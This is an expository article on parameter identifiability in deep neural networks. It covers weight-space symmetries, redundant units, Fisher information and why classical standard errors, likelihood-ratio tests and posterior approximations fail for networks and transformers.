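# Parameter identifiability in deep neural networks and its consequences for uncertainty estimates and statistical tests

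## What does it mean for a network's weights to be identified?

A statistical model is identifiable when different parameter values always predict different distributions for the data, so that enough data could in principle single out the true values. Linear regression is usually identifiable, but deep neural networks usually are not, because many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function from inputs to outputs. No amount of input and output data can distinguish those settings.

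A network can predict well without being identifiable. Identifiability matters when someone wants to put a standard error on a fitted network's parameters, test whether the network needs a certain unit, or interpret a Bayesian posterior over its parameters, because the textbook formulas for these tasks come from theorems about identifiable models.

### A network as a statistical model

A feedforward network passes an input x through a sequence of layers made of units. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Two common choices are tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which returns max(0, z): zero for negative z and z itself otherwise. The output layer is usually a plain weighted sum plus a bias.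 With one hidden layer of M units and activation function φ, the network computes

f_θ(x) = v₀ + v₁φ(w₁·x + u₁) + … + v_Mφ(w_M·x + u_M).

Deeper networks nest this construction. The symbol θ denotes all the network's adjustable parameters, here the v's, w's and u's, or "weights" for short, biases included. The function f_θ is called the realised function, and identifiability concerns how far θ can be recovered from f_θ.

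To make the network a statistical model, add noise. In regression the usual assumption is y = f_θ(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The likelihood is the probability density that the model gives to the observed outcomes, regarded as a function of θ. For n independent observations its logarithm is

ℓ(θ) = −(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))² + constant,

so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising squared error, the standard training objective for regression. A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior density over θ to get the posterior. The two approaches sit close together in practice: adding the common penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training loss amounts to assuming a normal prior with variance 1/(2λ) on each weight, as Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, points out.

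The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function f_θ. Two weight settings that give the same function therefore have the same likelihood on every possible data set, so the ratio of their posterior densities always equals the ratio of their prior densities.

### Identified, but up to what?

Under the general definition, as stated in *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a parameter θ is identified when the map from θ to the distribution of the data is injective, meaning that no two values of θ produce the same distribution. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (Plummer, 2026) calls two values that do produce the same distribution "observationally equivalent". For a network with a known noise distribution and inputs that range over the whole domain, two values of θ are observationally equivalent when they have the same realised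 function.

No network with two or more units in a hidden layer strictly meets this definition, because swapping two units along with their connections changes θ but not the function. Work on networks therefore uses a weaker definition that ignores trivial symmetries, which are reorderings of the units in a layer and the sign flips (for tanh) or rescalings (for ReLU) that the activation function always allows. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines weights θ as identifiable if every other setting that realises f_θ is related to θ by trivial symmetries.

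This makes identifiability a property of particular weights and not of an architecture as a whole. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give the example of a network with one hidden unit, γ + δ·s(α + βx), where s(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) is the logistic curve. If δ = 0 and γ = ½, the network returns ½ for every input, whatever α and β are. In the same architecture with β and δ nonzero, α and β do affect the output. Without γ and δ, the formula is ordinary logistic regression, in which α and β always affect the output.

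An even smaller model can carry much of the theory. Let

y = a·b·x + ε,

with noise variance 1 and inputs scaled so that the mean of x² is 1. This is a network with one input, one hidden unit, no biases and the identity as activation function. The weights (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, ½) and (−2, −1) all realise the function 2x. Only the product ab is identified: the settings that realise 2x form the hyperbola ab = 2, and the settings that realise the zero function form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Anyone content to estimate β = ab has a one-parameter linear regression with nothing wrong with it.

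Arithmetic on the separate weights can change the function. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) both compute 2x, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), computes 2.25x. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this same two-weight model because the failure occurs when engineers try to merge trained networks by averaging their weights.

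For a unit with identity activation, multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number is a trivial symmetry. The weights (2, 1) are therefore identifiable in the network sense but not in the strict statistical sense. Both usages are reasonable, but the classical theorems require the strict one, so a proof that a network is identifiable "up to trivial symmetries" is not enough to justify using the textbook formulas.

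Identifiability can also be global or local. A parameter setting θ is globally identifiable if no other setting is equivalent to it, and locally identifiable if no nearby setting is. Preston and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ changes nothing, but the two solutions are isolated from each other, so the parameters are locally but not globally identifiable. Reordering a network's units also gives isolated equivalent settings. Rescaling gives a continuous curve of them, so some are arbitrarily close to θ and strict local identifiability fails. For networks, "locally identifiable" again means identifiable apart from the trivial symmetries.

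Identifiability can also be structural or practical. A parameter θ is structurally identifiable if unlimited noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it with acceptable precision. In the model f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, also from Preston and colleagues, any positive θ is structurally identifiable. But θ = 100 gives 1.01 and θ = 200 gives 1.005, a difference that modest noise will hide.

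### Fisher information

The usual tool for checking local identifiability is the Fisher information matrix I(θ). Take the gradient, with respect to θ, of the log-likelihood of a single observation (statisticians call this gradient the score). I(θ) is the score's covariance matrix when θ is the true value. For regression with normal noise it reduces to

I(θ) = (1/σ²) E[∇f_θ(x) ∇f_θ(x)ᵀ],

where ∇f_θ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights and the average E runs over inputs. For a direction v in weight space, vᵀI(θ)v is the mean squared change in output per unit step along v, to first order, measured against the noise variance. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions that data pin down quickly. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction in which a small step leaves the output unchanged to first order at essentially every input, and the matrix is then singular,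 that is, not invertible.

In the two-weight example, the gradient of abx with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax). Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over x, with mean x² equal to 1, gives a matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for every a and b. Its eigenvalues are a² + b², with eigenvector (b, a), and 0, with eigenvector (a, −b).

| Weights (a, b) | Realised function | Rows of the Fisher matrix | Eigenvalues | Rank |
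|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2x | (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 5 and 0 | 1 |
| (4, ½) | 2x | (¼, 2) and (2, 16) | 16.25 and 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 4) | 4 and 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

At (2, 1), the eigenvector with eigenvalue 5 is (1, 2). Moving a tenth of that vector leads to (2.1, 1.2) and raises the product from 2 to 2.52. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is (2, −1), and moving a tenth of it leads to (2.2, 0.9), where the product is 1.98. The product still changes slightly, at second order, because the direction is tangent to the hyperbola and a straight step moves slightly off the curve. At the origin, a step in any direction has no first-order effect on the product. Moving to (0.1, 0.1), for example, changes it by only 0.01.

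The first two rows of the table are for the same function but have different nonzero eigenvalues, so the Fisher matrix depends on both the function and the weights chosen to represent it.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that, under weak regularity conditions, strict local identifiability is equivalent to a nonsingular information matrix. A nonsingular matrix always implies local identifiability, but the converse also requires the rank of the matrix to be constant near θ, a condition that Preston and colleagues omit when they state the equivalence. For example, in the model y = θ³x + ε, different values of θ give different functions, so θ is identifiable everywhere, yet the Fisher information, 9θ⁴, vanishes at θ = 0, where the rank drops. Networks also have points where the rank changes, such as the origin in the table, and we cannot tell from a singular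 matrix at such a point whether nearby weights realise the same function.

A statistical model is singular if it is not identifiable or if its Fisher matrix is singular at some parameter values, and regular otherwise. Deep networks are typically singular. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to symmetries, redundant parameters and scaling invariances.

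Singularity need not be a defect, because regularity can limit what a model can fit. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that if the average outcome depends on the input at all, the best-fitting network beats the best constant prediction, under mild conditions on the inputs and the architecture. They also consider smooth models that can represent a constant function at parameter values where the Fisher matrix is invertible and where nearly equal functions must have nearly equal parameters. For any such model, they prove that some non-constant relationship exists for which the model can do no better than predict the average. These results concern the best possible fit with unlimited data, not what training finds, and they do not show that every non-identifiable model avoids this limitation.

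### Three classical theorems and where they use identification

We write θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate. We assume that the model family includes the true data distribution, that the likelihood is smooth, and that θ* is not on the boundary of the allowed values.

The first theorem concerns estimation. For large n, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ* with covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n, and the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors that statistical software prints. The proof first shows that θ̂ ends up near θ*. With more data the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, and θ* maximises that expected value; if θ* is its *only* maximiser, θ̂ has nowhere else to settle. The proof then uses a linear approximation. The average score over the data is zero at θ̂, so near the truth

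(average score at θ*) ≈ I(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*).

Solving for the error θ̂ − θ* requires multiplying by I(θ*)⁻¹, so I(θ*) must be invertible. The average score is approximately normal with covariance I(θ*)/n by the central limit theorem, so the error is approximately normal with covariance I(θ*)⁻¹ [I(θ*)/n] I(θ*)⁻¹ = I(θ*)⁻¹/n. In the example, the information matrix has no inverse at any values of a and b.

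The second theorem, due to Samuel Wilks, concerns likelihood-ratio tests. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the larger of two models instead of the smaller. If the smaller model is true and fixes k parameters of the larger one, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. The proof approximates the log-likelihood near θ* with a quadratic of curvature nI(θ*). Both fits must converge to the same θ* so that the proof can expand around a common point. The quadratic must also curve in every direction so that each freed parameter contributes one squared normal variable.

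In the two-weight model, the null hypothesis a = b = 0 fixes two weights, so applying the theorem gives two degrees of freedom and a 5 per cent threshold of 5.99. But the two weights together determine only one slope, so the statistic has one degree of freedom and the correct threshold is 3.84. A test that uses 5.99 rejects a true null hypothesis about 1.4 per cent of the time instead of 5. This failure is mild because the correct distribution is still chi-square, which is often not the case for networks with nonlinear units.

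The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the corresponding result for Bayesian inference. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at θ̂ with covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n, for any prior whose density is continuous and positive around θ*. The theorem requires θ* to be unique because the data must be able to rule out every parameter value outside a small neighbourhood of θ*. It requires I(θ*) to be invertible because, inside that neighbourhood, the curvature of the log-likelihood has to grow in every direction for the data to outweigh the prior. The likelihood is constant along the hyperbola ab = 2, so the ratio of posterior densities at any two points on it equals the ratio of their prior densities, however many observations there are. Rügamer concludes more generally that a network's posterior may concentrate on a single function while remaining spread out over the weights.

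In geometric terms, the shared assumption of classical large-sample theory is that the optimum is isolated and has a nondegenerate Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), so the error surface around it is a bowl (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). In the example with a true product of zero, the expected squared error in excess of the noise is a²b². This surface is zero along both axes and rises only as t⁴ along the diagonal a = b = t, so no quadratic bowl approximates it at the origin, even in a very small neighborhood.

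### Three sources of non-identification

A network's weights can be unidentified because of its architecture, because it has hidden units that the true function does not need, or because there is too little data. All three causes can occur in the two-weight model, and they call for different responses.

When the true product is 2, a and b are unidentified only because of the architecture's symmetries. These symmetries are present at every setting of the weights and no amount of data removes them, but they don't affect predictions, and a convention can often eliminate them. For instance, setting a = 1 turns the example into an ordinary regression that estimates b. Reorderings and sign flips cause even fewer problems, since they produce separate copies of the same solution and leave the neighbourhood of each copy unchanged.

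When the true product is 0, the hidden unit is redundant. If either a or b is 0, the other has no effect. Unlike architectural symmetry, this extra freedom exists only at particular weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that, within a broad class of regular maps, scaling and permutation are the only transformations of a ReLU network's entire weight space that preserve its function, and that the redundancies at degenerate weights do not extend to any such transformation. Redundant units complicate statistics because their presence depends on the unknown true function. A test of whether a unit is needed relies on the distribution of the test statistic when the unit is not needed, which is where the classical derivation breaks down.

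Finite data can leave weights undetermined even when the function would determine them. If every recorded x were 0, the observations would carry no information about a, b or their product. More generally, the Fisher matrix computed from n observed inputs of a network with a single output has rank at most n. With 100 observations and 1,000 weights, there are therefore at least 900 independent directions in which changing the weights has no first-order effect on the outputs at those inputs. Unlike in the other two cases, more observations at well-chosen inputs can help. This case also matters more, because weights that agree on all the observed inputs may compute different functions and so make different predictions on the next input.

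## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

A network with one input and two tanh units is enough to show both the symmetries of an architecture and the extra freedom that comes with redundant units:

f(x) = 1 + 2·tanh(3x − 1) + 4·tanh(x + 2).

Each hidden unit has an output weight, an input weight and a bias, so we can write the two units here as the triples (2, 3, −1) and (4, 1, 2).

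### Reorderings, sign flips and rescalings

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping the two triples leaves f unchanged. A layer of M units has M! orderings, or 3,628,800 when M = 10.

Tanh also satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Replacing (2, 3, −1) with (−2, −3, 1) gives −2·tanh(−3x + 1), which equals 2·tanh(3x − 1). Each unit's signs can be flipped independently, so there are 2^M combinations of signs. The small network therefore has 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent settings, and a layer of ten tanh units has 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200. In a deeper network, the counts for the hidden layers multiply, so three layers of ten units have about 5 × 10²⁸ equivalent settings.

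ReLU units have no sign flip, but they can be rescaled, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c. If the first unit were a ReLU, the triples (2, 3, −1), (1, 6, −2) and (0.2, 30, −10) would all contribute the same function. Each hidden unit has its own continuous curve of such triples, so in a network with ten units, each of the 3,628,800 orderings gives a ten-dimensional surface of equivalent weights. A ten-unit ReLU network with one input has 31 weights, so small changes to them can alter the function in at most 21 independent directions.

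The starting point of training can determine where the fitted weights end up on such a curve, which the data cannot do. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects results on gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For a ReLU unit, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of the outgoing and incoming weights constant. In the two-weight model y = a·b·x + ε, the constant quantity is a² − b². If the data give a fitted slope of 2, training that starts at (a, b) = (1, 1) ends at (√2, √2), and training that starts at (√3, 0) ends at (2, 1).

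The survey also covers batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input across a batch of examples, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities.

| Component | Change that preserves the function | Equivalent settings |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer of M interchangeable units | Reorder the units | M! copies |
| Tanh layer | Flip the signs of a unit's weights | 2^M copies |
| ReLU layer | Multiply a unit's input weights and bias by c > 0, divide its output weights by c | M continuous directions |
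| Layer with identity activation | Apply any invertible matrix to the layer and its inverse to the next | M² continuous directions |
| Batch normalisation | Multiply a unit's input weights by c > 0 | M continuous directions |
| Softmax output | Add the same vector to the weights of every class | One continuous direction per input to the layer |

### Dead, constant and duplicated units

Suppose the second unit's output weight falls from 4 to 0, so its triple becomes (0, 1, 2). Changing the triple to (0, −50, 7) would leave the function unchanged, because nothing the unit computes reaches the output. In a network with d inputs, d + 1 parameters of such a dead unit, its input weights and bias, can take any values.

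If the second unit's input weight is 0 instead, its triple is (4, 0, 2) and it contributes 4·tanh(2) ≈ 3.856 for every x. This constant adds to the output bias of 1, and the two affect the function only through their sum, 4.856.

If both units have the same input weight and bias, as in (2, 3, −1) and (4, 3, −1), together they compute 6·tanh(3x − 1). Only the sum of the output weights affects the function, so −100 and 106 would give the same result as 2 and 4. Two tanh units are also redundant if their input weights and biases are negatives of each other, but then the function depends on the difference of the output weights.

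Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, uses these conditions in an algorithm that tests whether two tanh networks with one hidden layer are equivalent. The algorithm absorbs redundant units, one at a time, into other units or the output bias. It then flips signs so that the remaining units have positive input weights, and sorts the units. Two parameter settings give the same function exactly when the algorithm reduces them to the same result.

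ReLU networks have a further redundancy, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Two opposed ReLU units can therefore compute the same straight line with their kink at any position. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1 both equal x, although no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) classifies activation functions by whether they permit such combinations.

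If a network's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that it contains a dead, constant or duplicated unit is zero. But if a tanh network has more units than the true function needs, every setting of the weights that realises the true function contains at least one such unit, and so belongs to this probability-zero set.

### From isolated points to connected surfaces

Let the true function be 2·tanh(3x), and leave out all biases for simplicity. A network with one tanh unit, v·tanh(wx), realises this function at exactly two points, (v, w) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3). A network with two units,

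v₁·tanh(w₁x) + v₂·tanh(w₂x),

realises it along twelve straight lines in the four-dimensional space of weights. In the table, t stands for any real number.

| Redundancy | Equivalent weights (v₁, w₁, v₂, w₂) |
|---|---|
| Unit 2 has zero output weight | (2, 3, 0, t) and (−2, −3, 0, t) |
| Unit 1 has zero output weight | (0, t, 2, 3) and (0, t, −2, −3) |
| Unit 2 has zero input weight | (2, 3, t, 0) and (−2, −3, t, 0) |
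| Unit 1 has zero input weight | (t, 0, 2, 3) and (t, 0, −2, −3) |
| The units have equal input weights | (t, 3, 2 − t, 3) and (t, −3, −2 − t, −3) |
| The units have opposite input weights | (t, 3, t − 2, −3) and (t, −3, t + 2, 3) |

The lines cross, so a path of three straight segments can swap the two units without changing the function at any point on the way. At (2, 3, 0, 0), only unit 1 contributes to the output. Unit 2 has an output weight of zero, so its input weight can rise to 3, giving (2, 3, 0, 3). The units now have the same input weight, so output weight can shift from unit 1 to unit 2, through (1, 3, 1, 3) to (0, 3, 2, 3). Unit 1 now has an output weight of zero, so its input weight can return to zero, giving (0, 0, 2, 3).

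A similar path produces the sign flip. From (0, 0, 2, 3), unit 1's input weight can move to −3. Both output weights can then decrease together by 2, which brings the network to (−2, −3, 0, 3). The spare unit therefore connects reorderings and sign flips that were isolated from one another, so they all belong to a single connected set. The eight lines with dead or duplicated units form a closed loop, and each of the four lines with a zero input weight crosses that loop once.

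Restoring the biases adds a dimension for dead and constant units, while duplicated units still give lines. A dead unit has a free input weight and a free bias, so its equivalent settings form a plane. A constant unit gives a curved two-dimensional surface, along which the output bias cancels v₂·tanh(u₂). *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (Rynkiewicz, 2008) rules out constant units by requiring every input weight vector to have a minimum length. Dead and duplicated units are still allowed, so the weights remain unidentified.

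Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a general version for smooth activation functions. If a minimal network's best setting is unique apart from reorderings of its units, adding one unit to each hidden layer is enough to join all the reordered copies. For a single hidden layer without biases, sign-flip symmetries or rescaling symmetries, they also count the flat pieces that make up the joined set. There are 12 pieces when the function needs two units and the network has three, and 239,500,800 when the function needs ten and the network has eleven. For tanh networks in which at least half the units are redundant, Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

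The Fisher matrix can also lose rank in directions that change the function. On the line (2, 3, 0, t) it has rank 3 for most values of t, and its null direction runs along that line. At (1, 3, 1, 3) the rank is only 2, although a single line of equivalent weights passes through that point. The second null direction moves the two input weights apart, say to 3.1 and 2.9. At x = 0.3 this changes the output by about 0.0006, whereas raising only one of them to 3.1 changes it by about 0.014. The first-order effects of raising one weight and lowering the other cancel, leaving a second-order effect, so data distinguish one unit from two similar ones only weakly.

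Training does reach these sets, at least in controlled conditions. Şimşek and colleagues generated noise-free data from a network with four hidden units, then used it to train 50 networks with ten hidden units each. All 50 reached losses below 10⁻¹⁶. Every one of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose output weights summed to zero. These groups included 34 single units with zero output weight and 54 units whose output weights cancelled in pairs. With noisy data, the fitted weights would not usually lie exactly on such a set, but nearby weights can change in almost the same ways with little effect on the function.

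### Attention layers and transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain matrix versions of the two-weight model. They represent each token (a piece of text) by a row vector x. An attention head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by W_K to get a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging information across tokens. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information each token contributes and how it enters the output.

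Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with W_Q S and W_K with W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ preserves this product, just as multiplying a and dividing b by the same number preserves ab. The value and output matrices allow an independent change of the same form. If queries, keys and values have length 64, each pair of matrices has 64² = 4,096 continuous degrees of freedom, for a total of 8,192 per head.

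A layer with 12 such heads and token vectors of length 768 has 2,359,296 weights in these four groups of matrices. These weights can move in 98,304 independent directions, about 4 per cent of the total, without changing the function. The heads can also be reordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways that leave the function unchanged.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that no other weight settings give the same function if every matrix has full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Heads with the same product behave like duplicated units. For example, one head can be split into two that keep its query-key product and contribute fractions α and 1 − α of its output (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025).

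The number of free directions depends on how the transformer encodes word order. Adding a fixed position vector to each token preserves all these symmetries, but many recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so S cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues show that the permitted matrices rotate and rescale each two-dimensional plane separately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives their dimension as the head length if the rotation frequencies all differ. For a head of length 64, the query-key freedom falls from 4,096 directions to 64, while the value-output freedom stays at 4,096.

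Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Every query matrix in a group must then undergo the same change of basis. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that, without position encoding, these shared changes account for all equivalent weights near a typical setting. Putting twelve query heads into four groups would reduce the number of free directions from 98,304 to 32,768.

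Removing softmax from attention adds another way to rescale the weights. In the simplified attention that *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) studies, multiplying the query-key product by a nonzero number and dividing the value matrix by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If either matrix is zero, the function is zero whatever the other matrix is.

The feedforward layers of a transformer have symmetries too. In the common SwiGLU design, each hidden unit multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear term. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can rescale the linear term and compensate in the unit's output weights, leaving the gate unchanged. The paper also notes that multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. A ranking of heads by gradient size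 can therefore change while the function stays the same.

A transformer has all the symmetries of its layers, but it might have more, since a change in one layer could compensate for a change in another. Nguyen and Montúfar show that the layers' continuous symmetries generate all of the network's continuous symmetries if two parameter settings give the same network function exactly when they give the same function at every layer. This condition fails for stacked linear layers, because their combined function depends only on the product of their matrices.

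### Searching for symmetries by computer

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function. Mathematicians have proved completeness for some architectures, including tanh networks under suitable conditions. For most architectures no such proof exists, and each new design has required its own derivation by hand.

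Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, automate the search for symmetries by training an auxiliary network to map one setting of the weights to another. Training penalises transformations that change the original network's output or barely move the weights. It also penalises differences between applying two transformations in succession and applying their combination. In tests on small networks, the method recovered the known changes of basis in linear layers and the known rescalings of ReLU units. A separate solver recovered families of symmetries with up to eight dimensions without being given their number in advance.

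Some weight changes preserve the output only on a chosen set of inputs. With k inputs and more than k hidden units, one can alter one unit and then solve for new output weights on k other units that keep the network's output at those inputs the same. A solution exists whenever the activations of those k units at the k inputs form an invertible matrix.

Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a single 16-token passage. Their learned change moved the selected weights by a median of 0.069 per cent. Random changes of similar size disturbed the model's output scores on that passage about 129 times as much. In a smaller sigmoid network, the changed weights gave much larger errors on new inputs than on the inputs used to construct the change. Such transformations show what a finite data set leaves undetermined, but they need not be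 symmetries of the function.

The user fixes the size of the family of transformations before the search begins, so a search that finds no new symmetries does not prove that a list of them is complete. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the existence and number of symmetries in neural network parameter spaces "remain open questions".

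## When does the function of a network with smooth activations determine its weights?

If a tanh network has dead, constant or duplicated units, some of its weights can vary without changing its function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer has no such units, its function determines its weights up to reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a unit.

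### Sussmann's theorem

Take a network with M tanh units,

f(x) = v₀ + v₁tanh(w₁·x + u₁) + … + v_M tanh(w_M·x + u_M),

and three conditions on its weights:

1. Every output weight v_j is nonzero.
2. Every input weight vector w_j is nonzero.
3. No two units have the same input weights and bias, and no two have input weights and biases that are negatives of each other.

A network that meets all three is irreducible. Sussmann proved that a network is minimal exactly when it is irreducible, and that two irreducible networks with the same function have the same number of units and differ only by reorderings and sign flips. We can therefore check identifiability without searching through other weight settings. For ten hidden units, this means checking ten output weights, ten input weight vectors and 45 pairs of units.

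The conditions are necessary because a network that breaks one of them has a dead, constant or duplicated unit, and therefore some free weights.

We can see why the conditions are sufficient by taking the difference between two irreducible networks that compute the same function. This difference is zero for every x. Once we merge the terms for units that are equal up to sign across the two networks, it is a weighted sum of tanh functions, no two equal up to sign, plus a constant. If these functions are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero. An unmatched unit would keep its nonzero output weight, so every unit has a match, and matched units have the same output weights after any sign flip.

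The linear independence follows from the poles of tanh, the complex inputs where it becomes infinite, which lie at ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. With one input, the poles of the unit tanh(wx + u) lie on the vertical line through −u/w, and the nearest ones are π/(2|w|) above and below the real axis. Among the units whose poles share a vertical line, the one with the largest |w| has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the others, unless another unit has the same |w| and the same u/w, which would make the two equal up to sign. No other unit can cancel this pole, so the sum also has a pole there and cannot be constant. With several inputs, the same argument works along a line through the origin whose direction keeps the units distinct.

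The poles also show how the function encodes the weights. For the earlier example,

f(x) = 1 + 2·tanh(3x − 1) + 4·tanh(x + 2),

the poles nearest the real axis on each vertical line are at ⅓ ± 0.524i and −2 ± 1.571i. The first height gives |w| = π/(2 × 0.524) = 3. Choosing w = 3, the position ⅓ gives u = −1. Near its pole the unit behaves like (v/w)/(x − pole), and the measured coefficient of ⅔ gives v = 2. Choosing w = −3 instead gives u = 1 and v = −2, which is the sign-flipped copy.

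Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen extended the result to other activation functions in 1994. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) explains that the extension covers odd or even functions that are not "affinely recursive". Roughly, any linear relation among shifted and stretched copies of such a function splits into relations between two copies. The logistic and Gaussian functions qualify after a shift or rescaling. Because the Gaussian is even, a Gaussian unit's sign flip reverses its input weights and bias but not its output weight. *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks* (Helmke and Williamson, 1992) instead uses rational functions to settle whether the weights are unique for single-output networks with one hidden layer and almost any analytic activation.

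### From unique weights to an invertible Fisher matrix

Sussmann's theorem concerns exact equality of functions, but large-sample theory needs an invertible Fisher matrix. In the model y = θ³x + ε, the parameter is identifiable even where its Fisher information is zero. This cannot happen in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, states that the Fisher matrix of such a network is singular if and only if the network is reducible, provided the input density is continuous and positive everywhere. He sketches the proof there and published it in full in 1996.

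The Fisher matrix is singular when some combination of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights is zero at every input. Writing z_j for w_j·x + u_j, these derivatives are

1, tanh(z_j), v_j tanh′(z_j) and v_j x_k tanh′(z_j).

A dead unit makes the last two kinds of derivative zero. A constant unit makes tanh(z_j) a multiple of 1, and duplicated units repeat the same derivatives up to sign. If the network is irreducible, poles again rule out any further relation among the derivatives. tanh′ has double poles where tanh has single ones, so the two cannot cancel. A linear factor in x also cannot vanish at all of a unit's infinitely many poles.

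If a model has M tanh units and the true function needs all of them, the weights that produce that function form M! × 2^M isolated points, each with an invertible Fisher matrix. Fixing the order and signs of the units selects one of these points, and the classical theorems apply there if the weights stay within a bounded region. If the true function needs fewer than M units, the Fisher matrix is singular at every weight setting that produces it. In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu notes that asymptotic normality then fails, and likelihood-ratio test statistics no longer follow their usual chi-square distribution.

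Removing redundant units makes the Fisher matrix invertible again without changing the function. Fukumizu's active learning method removes them during training because it uses the inverse of this matrix to choose new inputs. It deletes or merges a unit when the resulting mean squared change in the output is below A/N, where N is the number of observations and A is a small constant.

Unique weights may still be very hard to estimate. The network

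100·tanh(x + 0.0001) − 100·tanh(x)

is irreducible, so only eight settings of a two-unit network compute its function and the Fisher matrix is invertible at each. Yet its output always lies between 0 and 0.01, so modest noise would make it indistinguishable from a network whose weights are all zero. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, cite a general theorem of this kind. For any depth and any activation in practical use, if the first hidden layer has at least three units, some sequence of network functions shrinks uniformly to zero while all weights that realise them grow without limit.

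### Reading the layers of a deep tanh network

With more than one hidden layer, the output is no longer a sum of simple tanh curves. Fefferman (1994) proved in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* that the function of a generic deep tanh network still determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reorderings and sign flips.

Fefferman and Markel summarise the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. The proof first reduces the problem to one input t and one output, then extends the function to complex t. Units in the first layer have evenly spaced poles. Near one of these poles, the input to a second-layer unit grows without limit and takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh is infinite. The second-layer unit therefore has infinitely many poles clustered around the first-layer pole.

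The function tanh(4·tanh(t)) has one unit in each of two layers. The inner tanh has a pole at height π/2 ≈ 1.571 on the imaginary axis. Below that pole, the whole function has poles at heights 0.37, 0.87, 1.10, 1.22 and so on, approaching 1.571. The spacing between the reciprocals of their distances from 1.571 approaches π/4, which determines the outer weight of 4.

Each further layer adds another level of accumulation. If we replace the set of all singularities with the set of points where they accumulate, and repeat until no points remain, the number of repetitions is the number of tanh layers. At each level, the number of separate sequences of singularities approaching a point gives the width of a layer, and their spacing gives its weights.

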